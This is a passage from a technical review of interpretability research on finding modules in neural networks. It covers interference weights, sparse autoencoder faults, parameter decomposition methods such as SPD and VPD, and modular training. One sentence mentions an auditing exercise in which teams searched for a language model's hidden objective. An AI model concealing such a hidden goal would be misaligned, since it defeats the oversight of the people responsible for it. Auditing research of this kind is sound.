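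In a second copy of the model trained from a different random start, the real connections were strong again, but the false ones were unrelated to those in the first copy. Comparing copies could help researchers distinguish real connections from false ones. In another version of the model, the features formed two sets that were never active together. The connections between the sets varied more than those within each set and included very large negative values, so false connections can be strongest between the parts that a researcher would want to separate.

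A more complex experiment shows how badly false weights can hide modules. Olah and colleagues designed a computation on 128 features, divided into eight separate blocks of 16, and trained a network to carry it out through only 16 dimensions. About 10 percent of the possible connections within each block were real, or roughly 200 in total. The trained network had a virtual weight for each of 16,384 pairs of features, and 14,336 of these pairs joined different blocks, where no connection should exist. Some false weights were as large as real ones, so no cutoff on size could remove all the false weights without also removing real ones.

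In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found the same problem in a trained one-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters. They wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between its tokens, positions, transcoder entries and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" favors "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse.

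Turner and colleagues scored each virtual weight by how much it affects the model's predictions, and tested samples of weights to see whether removing them raises the loss. Removing the least effective 70 percent raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a total of roughly 3.3, so a feature graph can look much denser than the computation it describes. Interference explains some of this density, but removing it still left about 99 million connections, too many for a person to read easily. Keeping only 1 percent of the weights, about as many as the model has parameters, badly damaged the model's performance. Nearly half of the weights in a random sample were helpful on average, if only slightly. They suspect that a better set of units, perhaps based on languages or parts of speech, would give a sparser graph.

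### Connections on individual prompts

Attribution graphs avoid many of these false connections by covering one prompt at a time. As *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains, researchers use SAE or transcoder features to build a simplified, linear version of the model for that prompt, with the attention pattern held fixed. They then trace how strongly each active feature affects the others and the output. Inactive features contribute nothing, but active ones can still interfere with each other.

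These graphs can contain hundreds of densely connected entries, so researchers have usually sorted the entries by hand into groups called supernodes. *ADAG* (2026) automates this with spectral clustering. It measures how similar two entries are in what drives them and in what they affect, then takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities, which is high only if both are. For example, similarities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a harmonic mean of 0.18, while their ordinary average is 0.5. This precaution is sensible because Lange and colleagues found that the two kinds of similarity often differ for neurons.

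*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to group and label the entries in an attribution graph. One graph contained groups related to rivers, although the prompt never mentioned water. Gemma-2-2B continued the text with "Fork of the Flathead River", so the groups gave information about the prediction that the prompt alone did not. But a group found on one prompt is a module only if it has the same function on other prompts.

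In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of ordinary neurons, rather than recovered features, that recur across ten million prompts. For each prompt, they estimated which neurons in Llama-3.1-8B most influenced the predicted token. They connected two neurons if both were influential on the same prompts much more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then searched this graph for communities.

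One community contains six neurons, each in a different layer, and helps the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of deleting it by KL divergence, which is 0 if the next-token probabilities don't change. The median was 4.99 on prompts ending in "an", while deleting six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. When they kept these six neurons and four that are influential on many kinds of prompt, and deleted the other 86,006 in the same layers, the median was only 0.053. Deleting any one of the six does almost no damage, so a researcher who tested neurons individually would have missed the group.

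The search found thousands of communities, including some for addition, closing parentheses and copying names from earlier in the text. They explain the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 percent of new prompts, but they explain the contributions of twelve or more layers on only 3.3 percent. Some modules can therefore be found among neurons without a dictionary. The remaining prompts may depend on computation spread over many neurons, or the search may have missed their communities.

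### What the dictionaries miss

Groups of recovered features can be no better than the features themselves, and SAEs have several known faults. A larger dictionary can split one entry into several narrower ones. A general entry can also fail to fire on some examples of its concept because a more specific entry has taken over its role, a fault called absorption. For example, an "animal" entry might fire on every animal except dogs because the "dog" entry already includes the animal direction. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, reports that absorption arises from the pressure for sparsity and that changing the SAE's size or sparsity doesn't fix it.

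The same penalty on total activation can split a module. Suppose each input to job A is either 0 or 0.5. When both are 0.5, the original two entries have a total activation of 1. A new entry that points halfway between them can rebuild the same vector with an activation of 0.71, which lowers the penalty. The entries for $a_1$ and $a_2$ then need to fire only when their input appears alone. Job A now has three entries, and no two are ever active at the same time. Grouping by simultaneous activity would split the job into three pieces, although the network hasn't changed. Counting activity over blocks of text, as Li and colleagues did, could rejoin the pieces if the job comes up several times in each block.

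An SAE can also rebuild activations fairly well without finding the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, three of four types of SAE explained about 67 percent of the variance but found almost none of the features, and one of these three found only 3. The fourth type, which keeps a fixed number of activations per input, found 99.9 percent of the features.

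When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the fourth type found 43 percent of the features and the others found 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common, so the modules behind rare abilities would be the most likely to be missed. In Gemma-2-2B, fully trained SAEs also left 11 to 15 percent of the variance unexplained. Grouping the dictionary's entries cannot recover any features in that remainder, because the dictionary does not contain them.

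Even a dictionary entry that matches a known direction may not be useful. In a toy model with 22 stored features, Bal found a close match for every feature, but for two of them the matching entry never fired when the feature was present. In a badly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matches failed in this way. The usual score also ignores sign, so one entry can count as a match for two features that point in opposite directions. By that score, a dictionary with entries only for $a_1$ and $a_2$ would recover all four features of the two-job network, even though neither entry would ever fire on job B.

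### Random baselines

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether high scores on language models show that an SAE has learned real features. They trained SAEs with part of the dictionary held at or near its random starting values. One version could move its directions only slightly, keeping a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with where they began. In another, the directions couldn't move at all. A third had a fixed random encoder, which largely determines when each entry fires. For one type of SAE in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, the scores were:

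| Version | Variance explained | Probe with one entry | Probe with five entries | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probes test whether a few entries can identify a property such as the language of a text. Guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing entries can alter one fact, such as the country a city is in, without altering others. Language models could also describe the entries of both versions almost equally well, with average scores of 0.90 for the fully trained version and 0.88 for the one that stayed near its random start. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that the entries are the network's own features.

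Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs, and their data give SAEs some support. Across models, layers and types of SAE, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-entry probes and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

The version that stayed near its random start also had more freedom than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its start can still have a component of length 0.6 in another, learned direction. But this is only a partial reply, because the editing score was still 0.68 when Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which reduces that component to about 0.3.

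Another defense of SAEs is that they may learn features collectively, so that a group of entries is meaningful even if no single entry is. This would matter most for modules. Korznikov and colleagues doubt it because the best random baseline in each setting came within 3 to 8 percent of the trained SAE when probes could use five entries. In the table, however, the version that stayed near its random start trails the fully trained SAE by 0.06 with one entry and by 0.13 with five. The advantage of full training is therefore larger when probes combine entries, at least in this layer. Five entries are still far fewer than a broad module would need.

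SAEs have also been useful in practice. Li and colleagues describe an exercise in which several teams looked for a language model's hidden objective, and one quickly found it with the help of SAE features. Shi and colleagues conclude that recovered features support detection and intervention in particular settings. But finding one hidden objective requires only a few informative features, while mapping a network's modules requires most of the network's features.

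### Changing the dictionary

A boundary between modules should depend on the network and not on which dictionary a researcher trains. Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs don't find canonical units, meaning a single correct list of features. Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, and their results suggest that seemingly basic features are combinations of more basic ones. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learn different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that similar behavior doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

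Modules could persist despite these changes. Two dictionaries might divide the features of arithmetic differently, yet deleting the arithmetic group from either could remove the same ability. But the entries could also group differently in the two dictionaries, as they did in the smaller and larger dictionaries for job A.

Comparing lists of entries can't settle this because the entries differ between dictionaries. A better test would be to train several dictionaries of different sizes and from different random starts, group the entries in each by the same rule, delete each group and compare which tasks get worse. If the pattern of damage is the same every time, the group boundaries probably belong to the network rather than the dictionary. Li and colleagues found the group for code and mathematics with all five of their measures of joint activity, which is partial evidence, but they used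 the same dictionary each time. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* is a more direct first step because it compares neurons and transcoder entries on the same graphs, for prompts about capital cities.

The test should also include dictionaries with random parts, because broad groups could appear even without real features. If code and English text produce activations in different regions of the space, random directions that point towards the code region would tend to fire together on code. They would also lie close to one another, like the entries in the groups that Li and colleagues found. The boundary between code and English could remain under almost any change of dictionary, but it would show only that the model's activations differ between the two, not that the model processes them with separate circuits.

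## Splitting the weights themselves into components

A dictionary of features describes what a layer stores, but a module also has to compute something, and the weights determine what a network computes. Deleting a group of dictionary entries removes stored information but leaves the weights that produced and used it unchanged. Even transcoders replace part of the network with a substitute of a different design. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) objects that such a substitute can perform computations that the original could not. An engineer also can't learn from the substitute which of the original weights to change.

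Parameter decomposition writes a network's weights as a sum of components, each with one number for every weight. A weight of 0.7 might get 0.5 from one component and 0.2 from another, so components can share weights much as features share neurons. Adding up any selection of components gives another network of the same design, which a researcher can run and test.

The method assumes that a network doesn't use all its weights on every input, because otherwise there would be no modules to find. A weight has no effect when it multiplies zero or feeds a neuron that ReLU sets to zero. A component also has no effect when it reads along a direction perpendicular to the current activations.

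### The two jobs in the weights

The two-job network shows what this approach can add. Its weights form two matrices, one leading into the hidden units and one leading out:

$$W_{\text{in}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{out}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ -2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of $W_{\text{in}}$ correspond to $a_1$, $a_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$, and the rows of $W_{\text{out}}$ correspond to outputs A and B. Let job A's component contain the first two columns of $W_{\text{in}}$ and the top row of $W_{\text{out}}$, and let job B's component contain the other two columns and the bottom row. The two components add up to the original weights.

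When only job A is active, the columns for $b_1$ and $b_2$ multiply zeros, and ReLU turns the negative sum for output B into 0. Shrinking or deleting any part of job B's component therefore doesn't change the network's output. Deleting job A's component leaves a network that does job B correctly on every input, including the mixed inputs that the full network gets wrong. The same division of the weights works for the modified network, in which each job returns both of its inputs and no division into subspaces separates the jobs.

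However, the two components still interfere with each other. Multiplying job B's weight for $b_2$ by job A's row gives $-2$, the same false connection found earlier.

### Three demands on the components

This division was easy to find because the jobs were known. In 2025 Braun and colleagues proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the first method for finding components without that knowledge. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes APD's three requirements. The components must add up to the trained weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be simple. A simple component spans few layers and has low rank, meaning its matrices read from only a few independent directions.

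All three demands are necessary. Without the first, the components could be new networks unrelated to the original. Without the second, a researcher could return each weight as a separate component. Without the third, the whole network could count as one component, since no input would need more than one.

APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on a given input. It keeps the $k$ components with the largest estimates and trains their sum to reproduce the original output. This requires a lot of memory, because every component takes as much as the whole network. Gradients can also be poor estimates of the effect of removing a component. The researcher also has to choose $k$ in advance, although nobody knows how many mechanisms a real network uses at once.

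### Rank-one pieces and random masks

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), the method that Bushnaq and colleagues introduced in June 2025, makes the pieces smaller. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top .$$

Each subcomponent reads along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along another, $u_c$. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate more mechanisms than a layer has dimensions. Researchers then group subcomponents into full components.

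SPD also replaces gradients with ablation. A small additional network predicts the causal importance $g$ of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 (the output doesn't depend on it) to 1 (the output needs all of it). During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a random mask

$$m = g + (1-g)\,r,$$

where $r$ falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. If $g = 1$, the subcomponent stays at full strength. If $g = 0$, it can have any strength from nothing to full. The masked network must still match the original output, while a penalty pushes the importances towards 0. Only subcomponents that the output depends on should therefore keep a high value.

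Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on the storage model with five features in two dimensions, where the correct answer is known. Each feature's column of $W$ should form its own component, because the network uses that column only when the feature is active. SPD started with 20 subcomponents, found the five columns and shrank the other 15 almost to nothing. The average cosine similarity between the true columns and their closest matches was 1.000, and the matches averaged 0.993 times the true length. With 40 features in ten dimensions, the figures were 1.000 and 1.010. APD's components were about 10 percent too short in both networks.

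A harder version of the test inserts a layer that passes its two inputs through unchanged. A transcoder with a large dictionary could split this layer into ever narrower pieces, each for a slightly different direction. SPD correctly found two subcomponents for the layer and five for the features. APD failed on this network.

SPD also split the network that the compressed-computation dispute is about. The matrix leading into its neurons has only 50 rows, so a standard matrix factorization would return at most 50 components. SPD found 100, one for each input. When Bushnaq and colleagues spread the neurons over two or three layers, SPD found mechanisms that span those layers.

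### Circuits that share weights

The storage model is an easier test than it looks because each of its weights serves only one feature, even though the features overlap in activation space. Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, consider it highly unlikely that circuits in real networks are separated this way, since giving each circuit its own weights would limit how many could fit. They use the term circuit superposition for circuits that share weights or, more generally, lie along overlapping directions in the space of all weights.

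To study this, they changed the storage model's task so that the network returns fixed random mixtures of its inputs, $y = Ax$, rather than the inputs themselves. If one output is $0.4x_1 + 0.9x_2$, for example, the weights that lead to it are used for both $x_1$ and $x_2$.

Local loss landscape decomposition (L3D) examines how the network would respond to changes in its weights. It takes pairs of inputs and calculates the gradient of the difference between their outputs, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect that difference. It then learns a set of directions in weight space, only a few of which are needed to rebuild any one gradient.

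In a storage model with five features, L3D found one direction per feature. The reconstructed gradients had an error of 19 percent, which Chrisman and colleagues attribute to interference between features that are active together. The error was lower in the network with shared weights, which has more dimensions. The researchers report that L3D recovers the circuits in their toy models almost perfectly, so sharing weights doesn't necessarily hide a circuit.

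However, an engineer can't simply delete these directions from the network, because they don't have to add up to the trained weights and a gradient describes only small changes. Moving the storage model's weights far enough along one direction did switch off the corresponding feature, but Chrisman and colleagues caution that this is less straightforward in more complex networks.

### Searching for the worst removal

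SPD worked on toy models but not on language models. When Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to larger networks, they found several faults that had not appeared in the toy models. One was that random masks can miss harmful combinations of removals. Suppose two subcomponents push the output equally far in opposite directions. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one does damage, so both should count as important. Random masks would often catch a single such pair, but with thousands of subcomponents, they produce the most harmful combinations too rarely.

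The new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), therefore adds an adversary, an optimization procedure that adjusts the masks of supposedly unimportant subcomponents to do as much damage as possible. Training then has to make it safe to remove any combination of those subcomponents, wholly or in part.

This requirement rules out inventing a separate component for every training input that gives the right output there, then adding a last component to make the total equal the trained weights. Each input would need only one component, but the result would be a lookup table with no connection to how the network works. It fails the new test because switching some of the other components back on ruins the output. The requirement also makes it possible to combine explanations. If one set of components is enough for French and another is enough for arithmetic, the two sets together should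 still do both.

VPD also fixes a fault in SPD that the two-job network illustrates. Both $a_1$ and $b_1$ connect only to $h_1$, so their columns can form a single rank-one piece. Suppose each input is active at 100 places in a batch of text, and the two are never active together. The network then needs the combined piece 200 times, or two separate pieces 100 times each. SPD's penalty is the same either way, so SPD may return the polysemantic unit $h_1$ without splitting it.

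VPD adds a penalty of $s\log_2(1+s)$ for a subcomponent that the network needs $s$ times. The penalty is about 1,530 for the combined piece and 1,332 for the two separate ones together, so it favors separating them. Bushnaq and colleagues had seen signs of this fault in some decompositions, where certain subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, one when the activations pointed along the reading direction and another when they pointed against it.

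### A language model in 38,912 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD on a four-layer language model with about 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens into vectors and back. The remaining parameters, about 28 million, form 24 matrices, which VPD split into 38,912 rank-one subcomponents. About 10,000 of these ended up in use, with an average of 205 needed at each token position.

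To test the decomposition, they ran the model with different selections of subcomponents. The last column shows how much of the original model's training it took to reach the same loss:

| Subcomponents | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

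Keeping only the subcomponents with importance above 0 lowers the probability of the correct next token by about a fifth on average. The model therefore keeps most of its ability, but a drop of this size corresponds to a large part of its training.

At a given number of active pieces, VPD did less damage than transcoders that replaced the same layers of neurons. But VPD was trained to match the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to match individual layers. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained both with the same objective, VPD was no longer clearly better, although its results depended less on the choice of objective.

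Some subcomponents have recognizable functions. Given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with probability 0.547. Deleting two subcomponents lowers this to 0.046, and the model then favors other closing marks, so choosing the mark seems partly separate from predicting that something needs closing. The experiment measured only this prediction, so it doesn't show that the deletion left the model's other abilities intact.

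Another example shows that a small circuit can seem complete when it is not. After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. With only six subcomponents left, the probability rises to 0.895, but it falls below 0.0005 when the adversary can bring back any of the others. A circuit selected to withstand the adversary has 150 subcomponents, and even then the adversary can lower the probability to 0.443. The six can produce the answer alone, but in the full model they depend on others to suppress competing answers.

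The same problem could affect circuits that researchers find by fixing or deleting everything else at once, including the string-editing circuits that Mondorf and colleagues found.

### Pieces that serve several jobs

Many subcomponents take part in more than one job. Of the 150 in the "princess" circuit, 95 also appear at the same position in the circuit for "The prince lost his", which is unsurprising because the sentences are so similar. But one subcomponent in the last attention layer appears in the circuits for both pronouns and brackets, and the model needs it on almost every token.

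The second layer provides a clearer example. An attention head sets how much attention each token gets by comparing a query from the current token with keys from the current and earlier tokens. One query subcomponent in this layer is important at 96.7 percent of positions. It directs attention to recent tokens when combined with one key subcomponent, and to punctuation and other text boundaries when combined with another. Deleting it sharply reduces attention to recent tokens in several heads, while deleting any other query subcomponent in the layer has no noticeable effect on average attention.

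A subcomponent like this is used for both pronouns and brackets, which suggests that some jobs share computation rather than having separate parts that are hard to find. VPD could also have failed to split the subcomponent correctly, but its extra penalty strongly favors splitting subcomponents that the model uses this often. To remove one job, an engineer would have to delete the subcomponents specific to it and leave the shared ones alone.

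### How far the removals can go

VPD only partly meets its demand that unneeded subcomponents be removable in any combination. To test it, Bushnaq and colleagues let the adversary search for longer and measured how far the model's predictions moved, using KL divergence:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

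Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most about 10.8. A long search therefore finds combinations of supposedly irrelevant subcomponents whose removal is worse than replacing the model with random guesses.

Superposition makes some failure under adversarial deletion unavoidable. Suppose 1,000 idle circuits each add a false signal of size 0.001, equally likely to be positive or negative. The signals mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.03 in either direction. An adversary that deletes only the negative ones leaves a total of about 0.5. To withstand such deletions, a decomposition would have to count every idle circuit as important.

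For this reason, the tests above make the adversary use the same masks on a whole batch of texts, so it can't exploit the noise on any single text. Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater robustness is possible, but they don't know how much is enough. The scores alone can't distinguish damage caused by ordinary interference from damage caused by a wrong decomposition.

### From components to modules

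Each subcomponent lies in a single matrix, so a module will usually consist of several. Bushnaq and colleagues group them by looking for the shortest description of what the model uses. Each time the model needs a group, the description pays

$$\log_2 k + \alpha R,$$

where $k$ is the number of groups and $R$ is the number of subcomponents in the group. The first term is the cost of naming the group, and the second is the cost of describing its contents. Merging two groups saves a name whenever the model needs both, but adds unnecessary contents whenever it needs only one.

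For two equally common subcomponents, merging shortens the description if

$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2},$$

where $q$ is the chance that the model needs one when it needs the other. With 10,000 groups and $\alpha = 1$, the rule merges two subcomponents if $q$ is above about 13 percent. With $\alpha = 10$, the threshold is about 60 percent. The size of a module therefore depends on a number that the researcher chooses. Bushnaq and colleagues didn't tune this number carefully and mostly studied subcomponents without grouping them.

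The rule also counts only subcomponents that the model needs at the same token position, so it could easily split a module that reads the word "princess" at one position and uses that information at the next.

Bushnaq and colleagues used emoticons to test how independently one small part of a model can change. Several subcomponents are active mainly on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". The researchers changed the output of one of these so that the model tends to complete emoticons as surprised faces, ":o". They compared this edit with LoRA, a common method that trains a small low-rank change to the weights. With ten training examples, LoRA had smaller side effects than the edit on nearby text but larger ones elsewhere. With 947 examples, its side effects were smaller in both places. The researchers chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents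 used only for them, so the result is limited evidence about broader abilities.

### Whether the answer is unique

Individual subcomponents can be arbitrary even when the decomposition is correct. For example, SPD splits the layer that passes two inputs through unchanged into two pieces, but any two perpendicular directions would work equally well. The network needs both pieces on nearly every input, so only their sum is meaningful. If unique modules exist, they will often be groups of subcomponents rather than single ones.

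Different methods can also produce different groups. In the compressed-computation network, APD split the matrix leading out of the neurons into 100 components, while SPD treated it as one component of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD was wrong because $k$ was badly chosen. But SPD also split this matrix into about 100 pieces when the penalty on importance was too high. In later work on VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues found that this splitting largely disappeared once they stopped masks from becoming negative. Researchers could recognize such mistakes because they had a good idea of what the toy network should contain, but they would know much less about what to expect in a language model.

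The best evidence that the language model's decomposition is stable is that it uses about the same number of subcomponents however many are available. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with between half and four times the original number available, and the number active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of active transcoder entries, by contrast, grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. VPD therefore seems to avoid the endless splitting that affects sparse autoencoders. But two runs could find the same number of subcomponents and still divide the weights differently, so the decomposition is stable only if the modules also match.

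### Cost and the missing test

The method takes a lot of compute even for a small model. The network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million parameters (calculated from its published dimensions), eight times as many as the model it helps to decompose. Training the decomposition took about 13 billion tokens of text, a quarter of the amount used to train the model. Shi and colleagues point out that the decomposed model is one to three orders of magnitude smaller than the Gemma 2 models, for which researchers have already published large sets of sparse autoencoders.

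Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model for only one kind of text to reduce the computation needed. This might be enough to find the parts behind a single ability, but it would not show whether other abilities depend on them. An engineer would therefore still have to test for side effects on other text before removing those parts.

Shi and colleagues also note that no outside group has audited these methods. In particular, nobody has tested whether the methods can separate real connections from interference in a network where both are known. Olah and colleagues question a more basic assumption of parameter decomposition, that mechanisms combine by addition in the weights.

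The networks that Linsefors and Bushnaq designed would be a good test of decomposition methods, because a decomposition should recover the known terms for each small network. The network trained on the fourth power of the error would add a case in which training produced the sharing, and researchers already know which of its neurons each function uses.

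## Training networks to keep functions apart

Researchers can also change how a network learns instead of analyzing it after training. If modules are hard to separate because different functions share neurons and weights, a network with less sharing should have clearer modules. Comparing such a network with an ordinary one tests this idea more directly than clustering or ablation does. It also shows how much accuracy is lost or how much more computing power is needed.

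### The price of separate modules

Suppose a storage model must store two jobs, with two features each, in two dimensions. A job's features are always active together, each job comes up with probability $p$, and the jobs are independent. If each dimension holds one feature from each job, in opposite directions, the expected squared error is $2p^2/3$. If each job has its own dimension, its two features have to merge into one direction, and the error is $p/6$. Separating the jobs therefore makes the error five times as large at $p = 0.05$ (0.0083 instead of 0.0017) and 25 times as large at $p = 0.01$.

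With four dimensions, the network could keep the jobs apart without any error. Separating them therefore requires either more dimensions or some loss of accuracy. The two-dimensional network with separate modules still has more features than dimensions, so dividing a network into modules doesn't by itself remove superposition.

### Penalizing connections between groups

Filan and colleagues trained small networks to have a low n-cut, and they report little loss of accuracy. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, use a simpler measure. They divide the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix into $k$ matching groups and calculate the share of the squared weights that stays within a group:

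$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j \text{ in the same group}} W_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2}.$$

This clusterability is 1 if no connections cross between groups, and about $1/k$ for $k$ equal groups drawn at random. In an ordinary classifier of small photographs, spectral clustering with two groups gave only about 0.6, where chance would give 0.5. Results for the language model Pythia-70M were similar. Golechha and colleagues therefore call the clusters in such networks highly enmeshed.

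They then rewarded clusterability during training by minimizing

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \lambda C,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward. They mostly used four groups of equal size and assigned neurons to them arbitrarily, because starting from better clusters brought no lasting benefit.

This training can remove connections between groups without harming performance. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder, as on a clock) perfectly, with every component completely divided. The training also made circuits in the photograph classifier smaller. When Golechha and colleagues pruned away everything that a class didn't need, the circuits left in ordinary networks had 61 percent more parameters on average than those in networks trained this way. The reward discourages only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 weights, so deleting those weights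 can't explain the difference.

But the groups didn't become more specialized than in networks trained without the reward, which also had groups that specialized in particular classes. In the photograph classifier trained with the reward, one group looked like a module for trucks. It could recognize trucks with the other groups switched off, and the network failed on trucks without it.

Language models showed even less specialization. Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma on chemistry questions and found hardly any specialization by question type, with or without the reward. The modular version also performed worse. In GPT-2, they tested whether a single group in a layer could produce the right prediction with the others switched off. After modular training, no group could do so for about 80 percent of the samples, a much larger share than in the ordinary model. The groups had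 become less interchangeable, but most predictions still required several of them.

One possible reason is that the researchers imposed the division on these language models after training, so the arbitrary groups may have cut across functions that already had their own neurons. This wouldn't explain the photograph classifier, though.

The first version of the paper presented modular training as an aid to interpretability. The July 2025 version has a new title and concludes that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected", but it keeps the finding about smaller circuits.

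In the two-job network, clusterability favors the same wrong division as the n-cut does. In the first layer, the groups that mix the jobs have $C = 1$ because no connection crosses between them. Grouping the inputs by job gives $C = 0.5$.

The clusterability measure contains no information about which inputs belong to the same task. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, supplies that information. As Golechha and colleagues describe it, the researcher decides which task each part of the network will learn, so that a user can later remove an ability. The researcher must therefore know the tasks before training, whereas clusterability was meant to let them emerge.

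Golechha and colleagues also argue that modular weights leave room for fewer features. Four groups of 25 neurons can hold far fewer nearly perpendicular directions than one group of 100. The argument assumes that each feature stays within one group. Dividing the neurons also limits only how many features fit, not how many the task requires. If the network still has to store them all, the overlap may move inside the groups, as in the earlier comparison of 50,000 features spread evenly or divided among ten modules.

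### Short connections and crowded neurons

An older method is inspired by the brain, where long connections require more resources and neurons that work together tend to be close to each other. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduced brain-inspired modular training, which gives each artificial neuron a position in space and penalizes connections according to their length. The method also sometimes swaps the positions of neurons when this shortens the connections. In small networks, neurons that work together end up side by side, so the groups are visible in a diagram.

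In *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani (2024) tested whether this kind of training makes circuits easier to find. He trained digit classifiers in several ways and looked for the neurons that detect closed circles, which an 8 has and a 3 lacks. He copied activations from the network's run on an 8 into its run on a 3, one neuron at a time, and kept the neurons that best restored the output for the 8. He did the same for straight lines.

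The table gives the average difference between the output of the resulting circuit and that of the whole network, so lower is better:

| Training | Circles | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.94 | 7.12 |
| Penalty on the size of weights only | 2.34 | 1.38 |
| Brain-inspired modular training | 1.27 | 1.33 |

For straight lines, nearly all the improvement comes from the penalty on the size of the weights, which does not depend on position. The remaining difference of 0.05 is well within the margin of error. Modular training helped with circles, but the accuracy of the circle circuits rose only from 96.1 to 97.0 percent. Smaller weights may also produce smaller outputs, which would lower the scores even if the circuits were no better.

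Nainani also worried that removing so many connections could force the remaining neurons to serve several unrelated features, which would make the resulting groups hard to interpret. He listed this as a threat to his conclusions but didn't test it.

The two-job network gives some support to this concern. The original version has two hidden units and eight connections, whose absolute weights add up to 10. A version with four hidden units, one for each input, keeps the jobs completely separate with the same number of connections and the same total absolute weight. A penalty on the number or total size of connections therefore does little to favor the separate version, which isn't possible if the network has only two hidden units.

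### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained wide transformers with few connections to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

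To see whether this produced clearer circuits, they wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with everything else fixed at its average activation. At the same overall loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary ones. Some of this gap may come from measuring size by the number of nonzero weights in the circuit, since almost every possible connection between neighboring parts counts in an ordinary network.

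The circuits are small enough to follow by hand. The one for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects that a string has opened, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head then copies the second neuron's value to the place where the string has to close.

Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realized that a long list should dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. The complete sparse model made this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The circuit therefore let the researchers predict behavior that they hadn't used to find it.

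However, these parts aren't isolated from the rest of the network. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections, but the task uses only nine of them. Those of the bracket circuit have 283 connections. Some components respond to the same thing across all the training text, but others don't. In harder tasks, concepts are still spread over several components that also serve other tasks, though much less than in ordinary models.

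A small circuit can share all its hidden units with another job. Job A uses four connections in both the two-unit and four-unit networks, but only in the four-unit network can an engineer delete A's hidden units without harming job B. Gao and colleagues found that deleting a circuit severely impaired its own task. A double dissociation would also require the network to keep performing the other tasks well.

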